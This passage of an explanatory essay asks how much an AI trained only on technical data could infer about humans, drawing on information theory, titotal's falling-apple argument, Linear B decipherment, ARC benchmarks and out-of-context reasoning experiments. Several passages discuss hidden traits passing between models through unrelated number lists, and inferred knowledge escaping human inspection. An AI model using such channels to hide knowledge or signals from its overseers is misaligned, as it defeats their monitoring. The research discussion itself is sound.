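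Even if the bias is just as strong in bodies, it would mostly help a learner guess how the parts of a hand are related. Fingers that follow one repeated plan take less information to specify than fingers with unrelated plans, and a left hand that mirrors the right needs few extra instructions. So a learner that knew one hand had five fingers could reasonably expect the other to have five, but it would have to get the number five from another source.

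### Human artifacts

Technical data about artifacts can carry information about particular bodies, because people make things for other people to use. Lin and colleagues expect human-made data such as drawings and music to be more complex than data from simple physical systems, but much closer to natural data than to random functions. To learn anything about the users, though, a learner has to work out which features of an object are there because of them.

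A learner who sees drawings of a hammer with a steel handle 3 centimetres thick can use the properties of steel to calculate how thick the handle must be to survive the blows. If the answer is 1 centimetre, strength doesn't explain the other 2, and one possible explanation is that the handle has to fill whatever grips it. This inference requires physics to separate the two explanations, and also the idea that someone holds the hammer. If the handle were wooden and had to be 3 centimetres thick just to avoid breaking, the learner could infer much less about hands from its thickness.

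A learner could suspect that the gap between keyboard keys and the size of a push button have a common cause, such as fingertips of a certain width, without having studied any other makers. But designs often share a measurement only because engineers follow a standard or reuse an older design, and such copies add no further evidence about hands.

### What a television suggests about its viewers

An old colour television shows how mixed the evidence can be. Suppose its design files contain no pictures or descriptions of anyone watching. They do describe phosphors that glow red, green or blue when electrons hit them, and a beam of electrons that sweeps across the screen 60 times a second.

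From physics alone, a learner could calculate the wavelengths and brightness of a television's light and how quickly each spot on the screen fades. To learn about the television's makers, the learner has to assume that they look at the screen and want its colours to match those of real scenes.

Given that assumption, the number of phosphors suggests how many types of colour receptor the makers have. An eye with several types reduces any light to one number for each type. A screen with three phosphors has only three brightnesses to adjust, so in general it can match at most three of those numbers at once. Makers with four types of receptor would usually see the wrong colours, and makers with two could have saved money by leaving out one phosphor. The best guess is three types, which is correct for most people.

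The upper limit of three follows from mathematics once we assume that the makers want accurate colours. The lower limit depends on whether makers avoid unnecessary parts. Knowledge of other makers would help a learner judge how reliable both assumptions are. Black-and-white televisions show that the inference can fail. They adjust only one brightness at each spot, so the same reasoning would imply that their viewers have a single type of receptor, but people with three types watched them for decades.

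The refresh rate is a weaker clue to the makers' eyesight because it also depended on their electricity supply. Each spot on the screen glows only briefly, so viewers with fast enough vision would see the picture flicker. If the makers wanted a steady picture, their eyes probably blur together flashes that come 60 times a second. But televisions in North America used a rate matched to the electricity supply there, which alternates 60 times a second, and European ones used 50 for the same reason.

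A learner that had files from both continents might wrongly conclude that viewers on each had different eyesight. If it also had records of the power grids, it could work out that the rates came from the electricity supply and that viewers' eyes could accept either one. It would then have corrected an error about people using data that contained no direct information about them.

The numbers in the files are yet another clue. If they are in base ten, the makers may have learned to count on ten fingers. Physics provides no help here, since calculations come out the same in any base. The link depends entirely on how makers tend to choose a base. Suppose a learner again allows for three to eight fingers on each of two hands, all equally likely. It thinks that half of all species use their total number of fingers as a base and that the other half choose equally among 20 bases. Seeing base ten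 would then give five fingers per hand a probability of

0.525 / (0.525 + 5 × 0.025) = 0.81.

The result depends on percentages I made up for the example. Getting real ones would require surveying many species that invented arithmetic.

Humans have used several number bases. The Babylonians counted in sixties, the Maya in twenties, and speakers of Yuki, a Californian language, counted in eights by using the gaps between their fingers.

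The learner could also count the same evidence twice. If the ten keys on the control panel are for entering digits, there are ten because the makers use base ten. The number of keys is then no evidence about the makers' fingers beyond the base itself, although the division into two groups of five still might be.

### Compressible data with no link to people

All of these regularities make some data more predictable from other data, but they don't guarantee that a learner's data is connected to the particular human fact it is trying to infer. A table of the strength of steel at different temperatures may compress to a short formula, but the formula would be the same however many fingers its discoverers had. If nothing else in the table depends on their number of fingers either, the mutual information between the table and that number is zero.

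If data contain no information about a fact, better analysis can't add it. Lin and colleagues use a standard result called the data processing inequality, which states that nothing you calculate from data can have more mutual information with some other fact than the data themselves have.

A learner also can't always recover the fact by working out the process that produced it. Lin and colleagues observe that the output of a random process usually contains much more information than the process does. An instruction to generate a billion random bits is only a few words long, but you can't work out the bits from it. Evolution likewise combines fairly general rules with a long series of accidents. A learner might understand the rules perfectly and still not know how a particular accident turned out, unless some record of it reached the training data.

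Goldblum and colleagues did not test for such records in their compression experiments. They showed that networks can exploit structure within a data set, not that technical files reveal withheld facts about people. A learner could discover the formula for the strength of steel from a few rows of a table, predict the other rows almost perfectly and still give each possible number of fingers a probability of 1/6.

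## What would stay unknown even with the right prior?

Suppose a learner has the right prior. If 60 percent of makers put as many keys in a group as they have fingers on a hand, the learner gives this a probability of 60 percent, and its other expectations are just as accurate. The no-free-lunch objection then doesn't apply, because the theorems only show that a learner needs a suitable bias, and this learner has one.

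A learner with the right prior will still make mistakes. After seeing one control panel with groups of five, it guesses five fingers and is wrong 40 percent of the time. A prior that gave five fingers a probability of 100 percent would prevent those mistakes, but building it in would mean giving the learner the fact that was withheld from it. Otherwise, even a learner with a perfect prior depends on the evidence it gets and on enough computing power to use it.

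### How much evidence the data contain

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of a third sibling whose sex nobody has mentioned. The right prior is about 50-50. A learner without any human data might work this out, since natural selection tends to keep the sexes roughly equal in number. When one sex is rarer, parents who produce more of it have more grandchildren on average. But even with the right prior, the learner would guess wrong for about half of all third siblings. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* points out that family photos on the author's Facebook page might reveal the sibling's sex.

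Most evidence reduces a learner's uncertainty about a fact without eliminating it. Entropy measures this uncertainty as the average number of bits needed to tell the learner the answer. If the possible answers have probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. The mutual information between the data and the fact is how much seeing the data reduces the entropy on average.

In the control panel example, six numbers of fingers are equally likely at first, so the entropy is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. After the learner sees one panel, one number has a probability of 0.60 and the other five have 0.08 each, which leaves 1.90 bits of uncertainty. The panel therefore provides about 0.7 of the 2.58 bits the learner needs. A second panel by independent designers adds about 0.5 bits on average, less than the first, because the learner can already partly predict it.

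By the data processing inequality, no analysis of the drawing can increase the 0.7 bits, since anyone who has the drawing could run the same analysis.

Fano's inequality gives a lower limit on the error rate, based on how many bits of information are missing. The limit holds for every algorithm, so it applies to a superintelligence too. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) describes the inequality as the oldest tool for proving such limits and arguably still the most versatile.

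Take ten customs that history settled like coin tosses, such as which side of the road people drive on. There are 1,024 equally likely combinations, so it takes 10 bits to single out the right one. If a learner's data carry 4 bits about the combination, 6 bits of uncertainty remain, and Fano's inequality gives

error rate ≥ (6 − 1) / 10 = 1/2.

The proof counts the bits in a message. Suppose you know the right combination and want to tell it to someone who has the learner's data and guess. You first say whether the guess is right, which takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, you also name the right combination, which takes at most 10 more bits. The message therefore averages at most 1 + 10 × (error rate) bits. It must supply the 6 bits the other person lacks, so the error rate is at least 5/10.

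Being wrong half of the time is the best the learner can hope for with 4 bits, and it may do much worse. Suppose its data amount to a note that names one combination, which is correct half of the time and otherwise a random wrong one. The note carries almost exactly 4 bits, and a learner that trusts it is wrong half of the time. Now suppose the data settle four of the ten customs and are unrelated to the other six. These data also carry 4 bits, and the learner knows four customs for certain, but 64 combinations are still possible, so its guess at the whole combination is wrong 63 times out of 64.

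People often don't need an exact answer. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends Fano's inequality to guesses that only have to be close. If the fact is a measurement with 1,024 equally likely values, such as a length in millimetres, this version implies that a learner with 4 bits of information about it will miss by more than three steps at least 30 percent of the time.

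These error rates are averages that assume the possibilities start out equally likely. If the right prior gave one combination of customs a probability of 90 percent, a learner could guess that combination and be right nine times out of ten with no data. How much a prior can help therefore depends on how predictable the fact was without data.

None of the calculations use the size of the files. titotal points out that a 400-megapixel camera gives you little more information than a Game Boy camera in a pitch-black room with the lens cap on.

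### What a falling apple can show

That remark comes from *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, titotal's reply to Yudkowsky's webcam passage. He reads the passage as claiming that a superintelligence would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list of theories after three frames of a falling apple, and would give general relativity a fairly high probability after one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass.

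titotal grants the superintelligence a good deal. It can do any mathematics it likes and has somehow worked out how the file encodes a picture. He accepts that the first few frames would teach it a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the patterns near its centre move further than those at its edge, some vanish at one side and others appear at the opposite side, and this suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame makes it possible to notice acceleration.

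But he warns against extrapolating from this early progress, because later frames add less and less. Once the learner is fairly sure that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, it can predict almost everything in frame 2,001 from the first 2,000. Extra frames sharpen its estimate of the acceleration, but slowly. If the measurement errors are independent between frames, halving the uncertainty takes four times as many frames of the same fall. Even with a perfectly precise estimate, the learner couldn't tell from that number what causes the acceleration.

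Many causes would fit the apple's motion. titotal suggests that the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, that the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or that objects might accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation seems far-fetched by comparison, because it requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture. Even a learner that suspected masses attract each other could not tell whether the force weakens with the square or the cube of the distance, since the apple's distance from the Earth's centre barely changes as it falls.

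The frames can't rule out the spaceship because, inside a small closed room, you can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. Einstein developed general relativity from this observation, so a learner that noticed why the frames can't rule out the spaceship would have found one of the ideas behind the theory.

A video of two apples falling side by side might even seem to count against Newton, because they don't visibly move towards each other. For apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, the force between them is

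6.67 × 10^−11 × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons.

Dividing by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10^−11 metres per second squared. The post gives 2 × 10^−12, which is more than ten times too low, and this error carries through to its other figures. In ten seconds, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres, which is 13 times the width of a hydrogen atom rather than the one width the post gives. Left alone in empty space, the apples would collide after about 30 hours, not five days.

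Even after the correction, the effect is too small for the webcam to detect. If each pixel covers a millimetre, 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel. titotal puts the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the attraction between the apples. Averaging over a huge number of videos might not remove the effect of the wind, because two neighbouring apples might change the airflow in a way that pushes them together. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, he needed very heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

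How far the blade of grass bends also depends on two variables the learner doesn't know, its weight and its stiffness. A blade twice as heavy and twice as stiff would have the same shape, so a picture can at best reveal the ratio of weight to stiffness. That isn't enough to separate gravity from the biology that holds the grass up.

General relativity is further out of reach, because its predictions for an apple near the Earth's surface differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion. Physicists told the two theories apart using evidence such as centuries of records of Mercury's orbit and photographs of starlight bending past the Sun during an eclipse. At the end of his post, titotal reveals that the apple and the grass in his pictures are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity. A superintelligence that confidently deduced general relativity from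 those two pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

### The replies to titotal

The passage makes a weaker claim than the one titotal tests. It says that the superintelligence is considering general relativity as a hypothesis, and that it might still find Newton's theory more likely. titotal anticipates this and answers that inventing a theory is not deducing it, since a monkey at a typewriter could write down the equations. But a learner could do more than the monkey without confidently deducing the theory. For example, it could single out general relativity as one of a hundred theories worth testing and give it a probability of 1 percent.

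But Newton's and Einstein's theories predict practically the same fall near the Earth's surface, so by Bayes's rule the frames barely change the ratio of their probabilities. If the prior made Newton's theory a thousand times as probable as Einstein's, it will still be about a thousand times as probable after three frames. Whether general relativity is under consideration then depends mainly on the prior and on how many theories the learner has time to examine. This defence therefore makes the passage about how much a mind could work out before it saw the apple.

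One commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* argues that Newton's theory only seems like the natural default because of how people learn physics, and that Einstein's equations might look just as simple to a mind that had spent the equivalent of many lifetimes on the geometry of curved spaces. titotal answers that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols and is much easier to program. The commenter replies that ease of calculation is a separate matter, since a law can be short to state and still very hard to solve. titotal later concedes that general relativity might count as simpler for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, including the theory of electromagnetism, but not for a learner with three pictures.

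Other commenters think that he concentrates too much on motion. They argue that apples and grass depend on chemistry, and that few possible laws of physics would produce living things, let alone someone who can build a camera. A real photograph also contains shadows, reflections and perhaps drops of water that bend light. These are fair points, and such evidence might let a learner infer much more than that things fall. But an ordinary camera limits the evidence, since it reduces the whole spectrum of light to three numbers for each pixel.

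According to another comment, a learner needs more than the laws of physics to predict the pixels in a video of an apple. It also has to describe the camera, the planet, the apple and where each of them is, which could easily take more bits than the laws do. An Occam prior may help it find the laws, but the rest of the description records how things happen to be arranged in one place, and most facts about people are like that.

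titotal's objections succeed against a confident deduction, and a learner with the right prior would agree with him, because it would know how many explanations fit three frames. Applied to the makers' hands, the weaker reading is too easy to satisfy. A learner that allows for three to eight fingers has had the right answer under consideration since before it saw a single drawing.

### Replaying evolution

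Biologists have long argued about how predictable such facts are. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a bed of Canadian fossils about 500 million years old, and letting it run again. He thought the result would be completely different. Many of the animals in the shale left no descendants, and he saw little reason why those particular ones died out. If *Pikaia*, a small swimming animal he took to be related to the ancestors of all vertebrates, had died out too, there might have been no fish, lizards or people.

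Simon Conway Morris, whose research on the Burgess Shale features prominently in Gould's book, came to the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected many cases of convergent evolution and argued that living things can work well in only a limited number of ways. In his view, if evolution ran again, different ancestors would lead to similar results, including eyes, large brains and eventually something with an intelligence like ours.

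An experiment with bacteria gives each of them some support. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical cells and kept them in the same conditions. All twelve evolved to grow faster and to have larger cells. After more than 30,000 generations, only one had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in their flasks all along. The laboratory had regularly frozen samples, so his team could restart that population from earlier points. Cells from later generations were much more likely to evolve the ability again than cells from early ones, which suggests that the ability depended on an earlier mutation the population had happened to acquire.

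For a learner, the dispute is about how much entropy the right prior has. Suppose that prior gives each outcome a probability equal to its share of replays. If 99 replays in 100 produce makers with eyes, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, and a learner who guesses "eyes" without evidence will be right 99% of the time. If the replays split evenly between two outcomes, the entropy is one bit, and only evidence from our own history can remove the uncertainty. If Gould is right, most facts about people are closer to the even split. Conway Morris's examples are mainly of general abilities and body plans, so even if he is right, a learner would still have to find out most of the details.

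The phrase "frozen accident" goes back to Francis Crick, who in 1968 discussed the possibility that the genetic code was one. The code has 64 three-letter words, each standing for one of 20 amino acids or for a stop signal. Crick suggested that chance might have settled many of these meanings early on. After that, any change would have altered many of an organism's proteins at once and probably killed it, so the code stayed as it was.

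If every assignment of 21 meanings to 64 words were equally likely, the genetic code would contain about 281 bits that chemistry could not predict. The true figure is smaller because words that differ by one letter often stand for the same amino acid or similar ones, which reduces the harm from copying errors. The accidental part of the code is very easy to recover, because nearly every living thing has inherited it. A learner could work out most of the human code from the genes and proteins of one bacterium.

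### Culture, and the need for a trace

Culture contains many more accidents than anatomy, and they are less permanent. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what a learner in 1960 would have lacked compared with one today. They count modern programming code as only a small part of the difference, because people wrote it using mathematics and older data. With unlimited computing power, a learner in 1960, or perhaps even Plato, could in principle have worked it out. They count trends in arts, culture and politics as information the 1960 learner would have lacked, along with measurements from new instruments such as modern telescopes. They call those trends chaotic, meaning that nobody could predict them even in principle.

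In a chaotic process, small differences keep growing. An unmeasured difference that doubles every day is about a billion times larger after thirty days. Each further day of prediction therefore requires another bit of precision about the starting point. Even if a learner knew how fashions or languages tend to change, its predictions from a past starting point would fail long before they reached the present. Similarly, an AI with only technical data can't derive a particular custom from general principles unless nearly every society would adopt it.

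A learner could still infer an arbitrary custom from a trace, which is anything in its data that would have been different if the custom had been different. For example, cars in countries that drive on the right usually have the steering wheel on the left, which puts the driver near the middle of the road with a better view of oncoming traffic. A learner that worked out this reason could tell from car designs which side people drive on, even though nothing in physics or evolution favours either side.

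The table sorts some facts about people by what made them true. Physical law determines some of them, and convergence makes others likely, but a learner can recover the rest only from a trace they left.

| Human fact | What made it true | What a learner could infer it from |
|---|---|---|
| People give off heat | Physical law | Thermodynamics, which applies to anything that uses energy |
| People have organs that detect light | Convergence | The evolution of eyes in many separate lineages |
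| Common words tend to be short | Convergence | The saving in effort for anyone who communicates |
| People usually have five fingers on each hand | Inherited accident | A control panel, or the anatomy of related animals |
| Some countries drive on the right | Historical accident | The position of the steering wheel in a car's design |
| An early researcher on electricity was called Ohm | Historical accident | The name of the unit of resistance |
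| The English word for bread | Historical accident | Possibly nothing in purely technical files |

Several of these inferences are less secure than they look in a table. A learner would find the word "ohm" throughout its circuit diagrams, but it would need some reason to suspect that units are named after people. The expectation that common words are short assumes that the makers have words. Where a fact belongs also depends on how precisely you state it. For example, convergence may make it likely that people can grip things without settling what they grip with.

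A fact cannot be recovered once every trace of it has disappeared. Nobody will ever know what a particular Babylonian farmer had for breakfast on a particular day, unless someone wrote it down on a tablet that survived. A learner with the right prior could give an accurate probability that it was barley, but more intelligence would not get it any further.

### Answers that are in the data but out of reach

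*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* uses the term "maximum inference" for everything that follows from a set of data, and argues that any real system will infer much less. Mutual information and Fano's inequality describe only this maximum, because they don't account for the work it would take to reach an answer.

Some answers are determined by the data but would take too long to compute, while others aren't in the data at all. Two ways of encrypting a design file show the difference. The first is a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. The scrambled file still determines the drawings, so Fano's inequality sets no useful limit, but a computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. The second method, the one-time pad, uses a random key as long as the file itself. Every possible file of that length then fits the scrambled file equally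 well, because each has a key that would turn it into that scrambled file. The scrambled file contains no information about the drawings beyond their length, so even infinite computing power wouldn't help recover them. Someone who saw both scrambled files couldn't tell which method had produced which.

Go is another case where only computation is missing. The rules fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but there are about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, far too many to check. A commenter on *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* offers AlphaZero as a counterexample, because it started from the rules of Go and chess and learned to beat the strongest existing players by playing against itself. The author replies that millions of practice games are a lot of processing. AlphaZero did need that processing, but it became very strong with a tiny fraction of the computation an exhaustive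 search would take.

The essay's example, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, makes the task look harder than it usually is. Thirty cities have about 4 × 10^30 possible routes, and a computer checking a billion per second would take ten thousand times the age of the universe to check them all. But a method from 1962 avoids most of that work by reusing the best partial routes. It takes roughly n² × 2^n steps for n cities, so the same computer could solve the 30-city problem in about a quarter of an hour. Using better methods, researchers announced in 2006 that they had found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest.

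Those methods don't work quickly on every possible map, and most computer scientists believe that no method could, though the essay acknowledges that nobody has proved this. So a claim that some inference is computationally infeasible may only mean that nobody has found a fast method yet, and a very capable AI might be better at finding one. A claim that the information is missing doesn't have this weakness.

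*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that inferences have to build on one another, which implies a minimum number of steps between knowing nothing and knowing the law of gravity. This general argument doesn't depend on any particular hard problem. The paper concedes that nobody can say what the minimum is, because nobody has defined the task of discovering gravity precisely enough to count the steps, and that it might turn out to be small. The argument also applies mainly to a mind that starts from nothing. The author thinks intelligent systems escape the limit by storing and reusing what they have worked out. An AI that had trained for months on physics and engineering would have taken most of the steps before it came across the control panel.

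A learner with limited computing time may also need more data than the ideal learner to reach the same conclusion, because it has to leave some hypotheses out. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a learner can guard against more kinds of surprise by adding predictors to its mixture, but that doing so systematically makes the calculation drastically longer.

A learner with unlimited computing power could simulate evolution any number of times, starting from the laws of physics and a young planet. It could count how many runs produced eyes, hands or five fingers, and settle the argument between Gould and Conway Morris. This would give it an accurate prior, but it would still need a trace of our own history to find out which runs matched that history.

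The limits on evidence and computation can both apply to a single file, such as a human genome. It has about three billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, so it fits into less than a gigabyte. Commenters on *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* disagree about how much of a person the genome specifies. Some of the necessary information is in the cell that reads the DNA and in the mother's body, and identical twins turn out slightly different. Still, the genome largely determines how many fingers a person has, while it contains almost no information about which side of the road they drive on.

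To work out the number of fingers from the genome alone, a learner would have to calculate how thousands of genes act together as an embryo grows, and nobody can yet calculate a whole body from a DNA sequence. With more data, the learner might avoid this calculation by comparing the genome with those of lizards and other relatives whose number of toes is known.

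## What have people and AI systems inferred from sparse evidence?

Archaeologists who find writing in an unknown script face a problem much like that of the control panel. They have a limited number of objects, they can't question the makers, and they can get more evidence only by digging. Two scripts from Bronze Age Crete, Linear A and Linear B, share many signs, but scholars can read only Linear B.

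### Why scholars can read Linear B but not Linear A

About 6,000 inscriptions in Linear B survive, most of them on clay tablets that palace officials used to track goods such as wool, sheep and grain. The script has around 87 signs for syllables and more than 100 others for goods and units of measurement.

In the 1940s, the American classicist Alice Kober learned a lot about the Linear B script without knowing its language or how any sign sounded. It had too many signs for an alphabet and too few for a script with one sign per word, so each sign probably stood for a syllable. She also found groups of words that began alike and ended differently, as Latin nouns do. In Latin, *dominus* means "lord" and *domini* means "of the lord". A syllabic script would write the end of the stem with a sign for *nu* in the first word and *ni* in the second. Kober could therefore infer that two such signs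 shared a consonant before anyone knew which one.

Michael Ventris, an English architect, built on her tables. He noticed that some groups of signs appeared only on tablets from Crete, and guessed that they were Cretan place names. If one was Knossos, spelled *ko-no-so*, he had the sounds of three signs, and the tables gave him clues to others. The words were Greek, although Ventris, like most experts, had believed the language was something else. He announced the result on BBC radio in July 1952.

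The following year, the archaeologist Carl Blegen gave Ventris's sound values a good test by trying them on a tablet that Ventris had not used. The signs *ti-ri-po-de* stood beside a drawing of a three-legged cauldron, and the words for vessels with four handles, three handles and no handles also matched their drawings.

If you know the language, it takes surprisingly little text to work out what the signs stand for. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in the 1940s how much coded text is enough to leave only one sensible reading:

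signs needed = (bits needed to specify the code) / (bits by which the language makes each sign more predictable).

A code that swaps each letter of English for another has 26! possible versions, so specifying one takes about 88 bits. The patterns of English make each letter about 3.2 bits more predictable than a random one, so around 28 letters of coded text are enough to identify the code. Matching 87 signs to 87 known syllables takes about 440 bits. Even if the language made each sign only 1 bit more predictable than a random one, 440 signs would be enough in principle.

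The roughly 1,400 readable inscriptions in Linear A contain about 7,400 signs. Scholars have approximate sounds for most of the syllable signs because Linear B borrowed them. The town of Phaistos, for instance, appears as *pa-i-to*. But scholars can pronounce many of the words without knowing what they mean, and *Writing in Bronze Age Crete* (Salgarella, 2025) and *The Wor(l)ds of Linear A* (Ancient World Online, 2026), a notice of a new volume of research on the script, both call it "still undeciphered".

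The main obstacle to deciphering Linear A is that its language doesn't seem to be closely related to any known one. Nobody has found a text in both Linear A and a known language, as the Rosetta Stone provided for Egyptian. The inscriptions also provide little to learn the language from. They would all fit on two pages if typed in an ordinary font. They average about five signs each, and many are just lists of names, goods and quantities.

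Scholars have still worked out a few meanings. One word, *ku-ro*, appears at the end of lists, just before a number that equals the sum of the numbers above it, so it almost certainly means "total". This inference needs arithmetic and some idea of what a list is for, but no knowledge of the language. An AI that had seen only technical data might well make the same inference.

Most of the other steps relied on knowledge about people. Kober knew how human languages form words, and Ventris knew Greek and the names of ancient Cretan towns. The tablets alone did not contain what he needed to read them. Linear A remains undeciphered. Scholars who study it have the rest of modern knowledge about people, but they lack a crucial piece, which is what language the script records.

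### Puzzles built around human priors

François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence is never fully general, and he later designed the ARC benchmarks to test learning from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Even a three-by-three answer grid can be filled in a billion ways with ten colours, so specifying the right one takes about 30 bits. If every function from grids to grids were equally likely, the examples would not help the solver with the new grid. Chollet therefore listed the assumptions that a solver should bring, based on research into what young children understand. They include the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things act towards goals, and that things can be counted, as well as basic geometry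 such as symmetry. The puzzles require no language or knowledge of a particular culture.

These priors strongly affect which rules count as simple. "Move every shape down until it hits something" is a short rule for a solver that sees shapes, but it becomes long and strange if the solver sees only separate coloured squares.

On ARC-AGI-2, the best AI score reported by the organisers, ARC Prize, rose from 3 percent in May 2025 to over 90 percent in 2026. This is strong evidence that machines can infer an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples. But the organisers kept only puzzles that people had solved, so the right answer is always a rule that human priors favour. The AI systems had also learned from huge amounts of human text, and developers could train them on published practice puzzles. Their success shows that a few examples can be enough for a learner with a well-matched prior, but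 not that a learner could get such a prior without human data.

Most of the priors on Chollet's list, though, are about the physical world rather than people in particular. A learner could perhaps pick up the idea of a persistent object from videos of falling rocks, but it would have a much harder time learning from them that makers of control panels like to give every finger a key.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI score at launch was below 1 percent.

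In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. It scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model. Only the first score is suitable for comparing models from different companies. The gap comes from the software, not from progress over time.

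The games also resemble the control panel less than the grid puzzles do, because a player can press a button to find out what it does, but a learner with a fixed set of design files can't ask for the drawing that would settle a question.

### Facts that no training document states

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early models behind ChatGPT, could infer facts that no single document stated. They trained the models further on documents that each contained a small clue to a hidden fact, then asked about the fact directly.

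In one experiment, researchers gave five well-known cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then trained GPT-3.5 on documents that gave only distances and compass directions between these cities and others at least 2,000 kilometres away, such as the 16,900 kilometres from City 50337 to Sydney. After about 5,000 documents per city, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. When asked to choose a typical local food from a list that also included foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one a probability of 57 percent.

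GPT-3.5 got the city wrong almost half of the time, even though the documents contained far more than enough information to find it. Exact distances to three known cities are normally enough to fix a location on a globe. The researchers made the distances slightly inaccurate, but someone with a map could average out most of the errors over thousands of documents.

The model could answer only because its original training had taught it where the known cities were, that a city called Paris was in the right place, and what people eat there. A learner given enough distances between cities, and no other information, could work out how the cities are arranged and roughly how large the planet is. It could not work out the name of Paris or what Parisians eat, because the distances would be the same if both were different.

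A second experiment used coins that landed heads either 70 or 80 percent of the time. Each training document showed only a few flips, but Treutlein and colleagues calculated that telling the coins apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122. Models trained on the 80 percent coin generally gave a higher probability to 80 percent than models trained on the 70 percent coin did. This difference was enough to tell which coin a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 cases for GPT-4. The models had therefore combined evidence from many separate documents, although they often did not state the right number when asked.

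The coins and cities had labels that appeared throughout the documents, which may have helped the models combine the clues. To check, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on pairs of numbers from two unnamed functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, with no hint that there were two. The model did better than chance at picking the right functions from a list, but still did poorly. Technical data is more like this experiment, since nothing in a set of design files is labelled "number of fingers".

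Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time probably could not do this in situations that matter for safety, because the hidden facts would be more complicated and the clues scattered among irrelevant documents. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5: its average error in predicting distances was about 180 kilometres, compared with about 280 for GPT-3.5. Both models are now well out of date, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models could infer.

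A related experiment from 2025 found that one learner can pick up things from data that another can't. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and several colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent, even though the lists did not mention animals. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points. So a person who finds nothing about owls, or about people, in a training set can't be sure that an AI will find nothing either. But the numbers came from a model with the same starting point as the learner, and nobody has shown that ordinary engineering records carry hidden signals of this kind.

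In spring 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model that can zoom in on parts of a picture as it reasons, and users found it remarkably good at guessing where ordinary photographs had been taken. The blogger Scott Alexander tried it on five of his own pictures, using screenshots so that it could not read the location from data stored in the files. It correctly identified a region on the border of Texas and New Mexico from a picture of a flat, almost featureless plain, and an area in the Himalayas from a picture of a pile of rocks. It did worse on a student's room and a close-up of a lawn.

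Five pictures are too few to give a success rate, but they show that a scene can contain much more evidence than a person notices, such as the colour of the soil or the type of grass. A model can use that evidence only if it knows what soil and grass look like in different places, which o3 had learned from enormous numbers of pictures that people had taken and described. Without that training, it would have had no reason to connect a shade of brown with Texas.

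### Learning from physical data alone

Some AI systems have learned from physical measurements without any human text. In 2022, Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University published a program that uses video of a moving object to estimate how many variables are needed to describe its motion. SciTechDaily describes a test with a double pendulum, one swinging arm hung from the end of another. Four variables describe it completely: the angle of each arm and how fast each angle is changing. After several hours of analysis, the program estimated 4.7.

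That is quite close for a program that had no equations of physics and started from raw video. The researchers then tried it on systems where they did not know the number of variables. It found 8 for a lava lamp, 8 for an inflatable dancing figure, and 24 for the flames in a fireplace.

The team had more trouble working out what the variables were. Two of the four that the program extracted for the pendulum corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with speeds, energies and everything else they could think of, and nothing matched well, although the program made good predictions with them. When they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones.

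This is a problem for plans to train an AI only on science and engineering and then inspect it for knowledge about people. The researchers understood the pendulum perfectly and knew what they were looking for, but still couldn't identify half of the variables. An AI that had inferred something about its makers' hands might store it in an equally unfamiliar form. Finding no obvious "number of fingers" inside the AI would therefore be weak evidence that it had not inferred the number.

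An AI may also predict its data very well without finding the cause behind them. Vafa and colleagues' *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines a transformer network that was trained on the paths of planets and predicted them accurately. To test whether it had also learned Newton's laws, the researchers gave it a small amount of new information and looked at how it filled in the rest. They call this method an inductive bias probe, because a learner's guesses reveal its assumptions most clearly when the data leave many possibilities open.

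If the network had assumed Newton's laws, it should have easily learned the forces acting on the planets. But it predicted the forces poorly, and when the researchers searched for a formula that described its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the network did not learn to represent the force of gravity internally, even after adding data to reach 20 billion tokens, the small units into which such networks divide data. By comparison, for a single planet circling a star, the planet's position and velocity at one moment and the star's mass are enough to calculate the planet's whole future path. A learner that already considered Newton's law probable would have needed a tiny fraction of the data.

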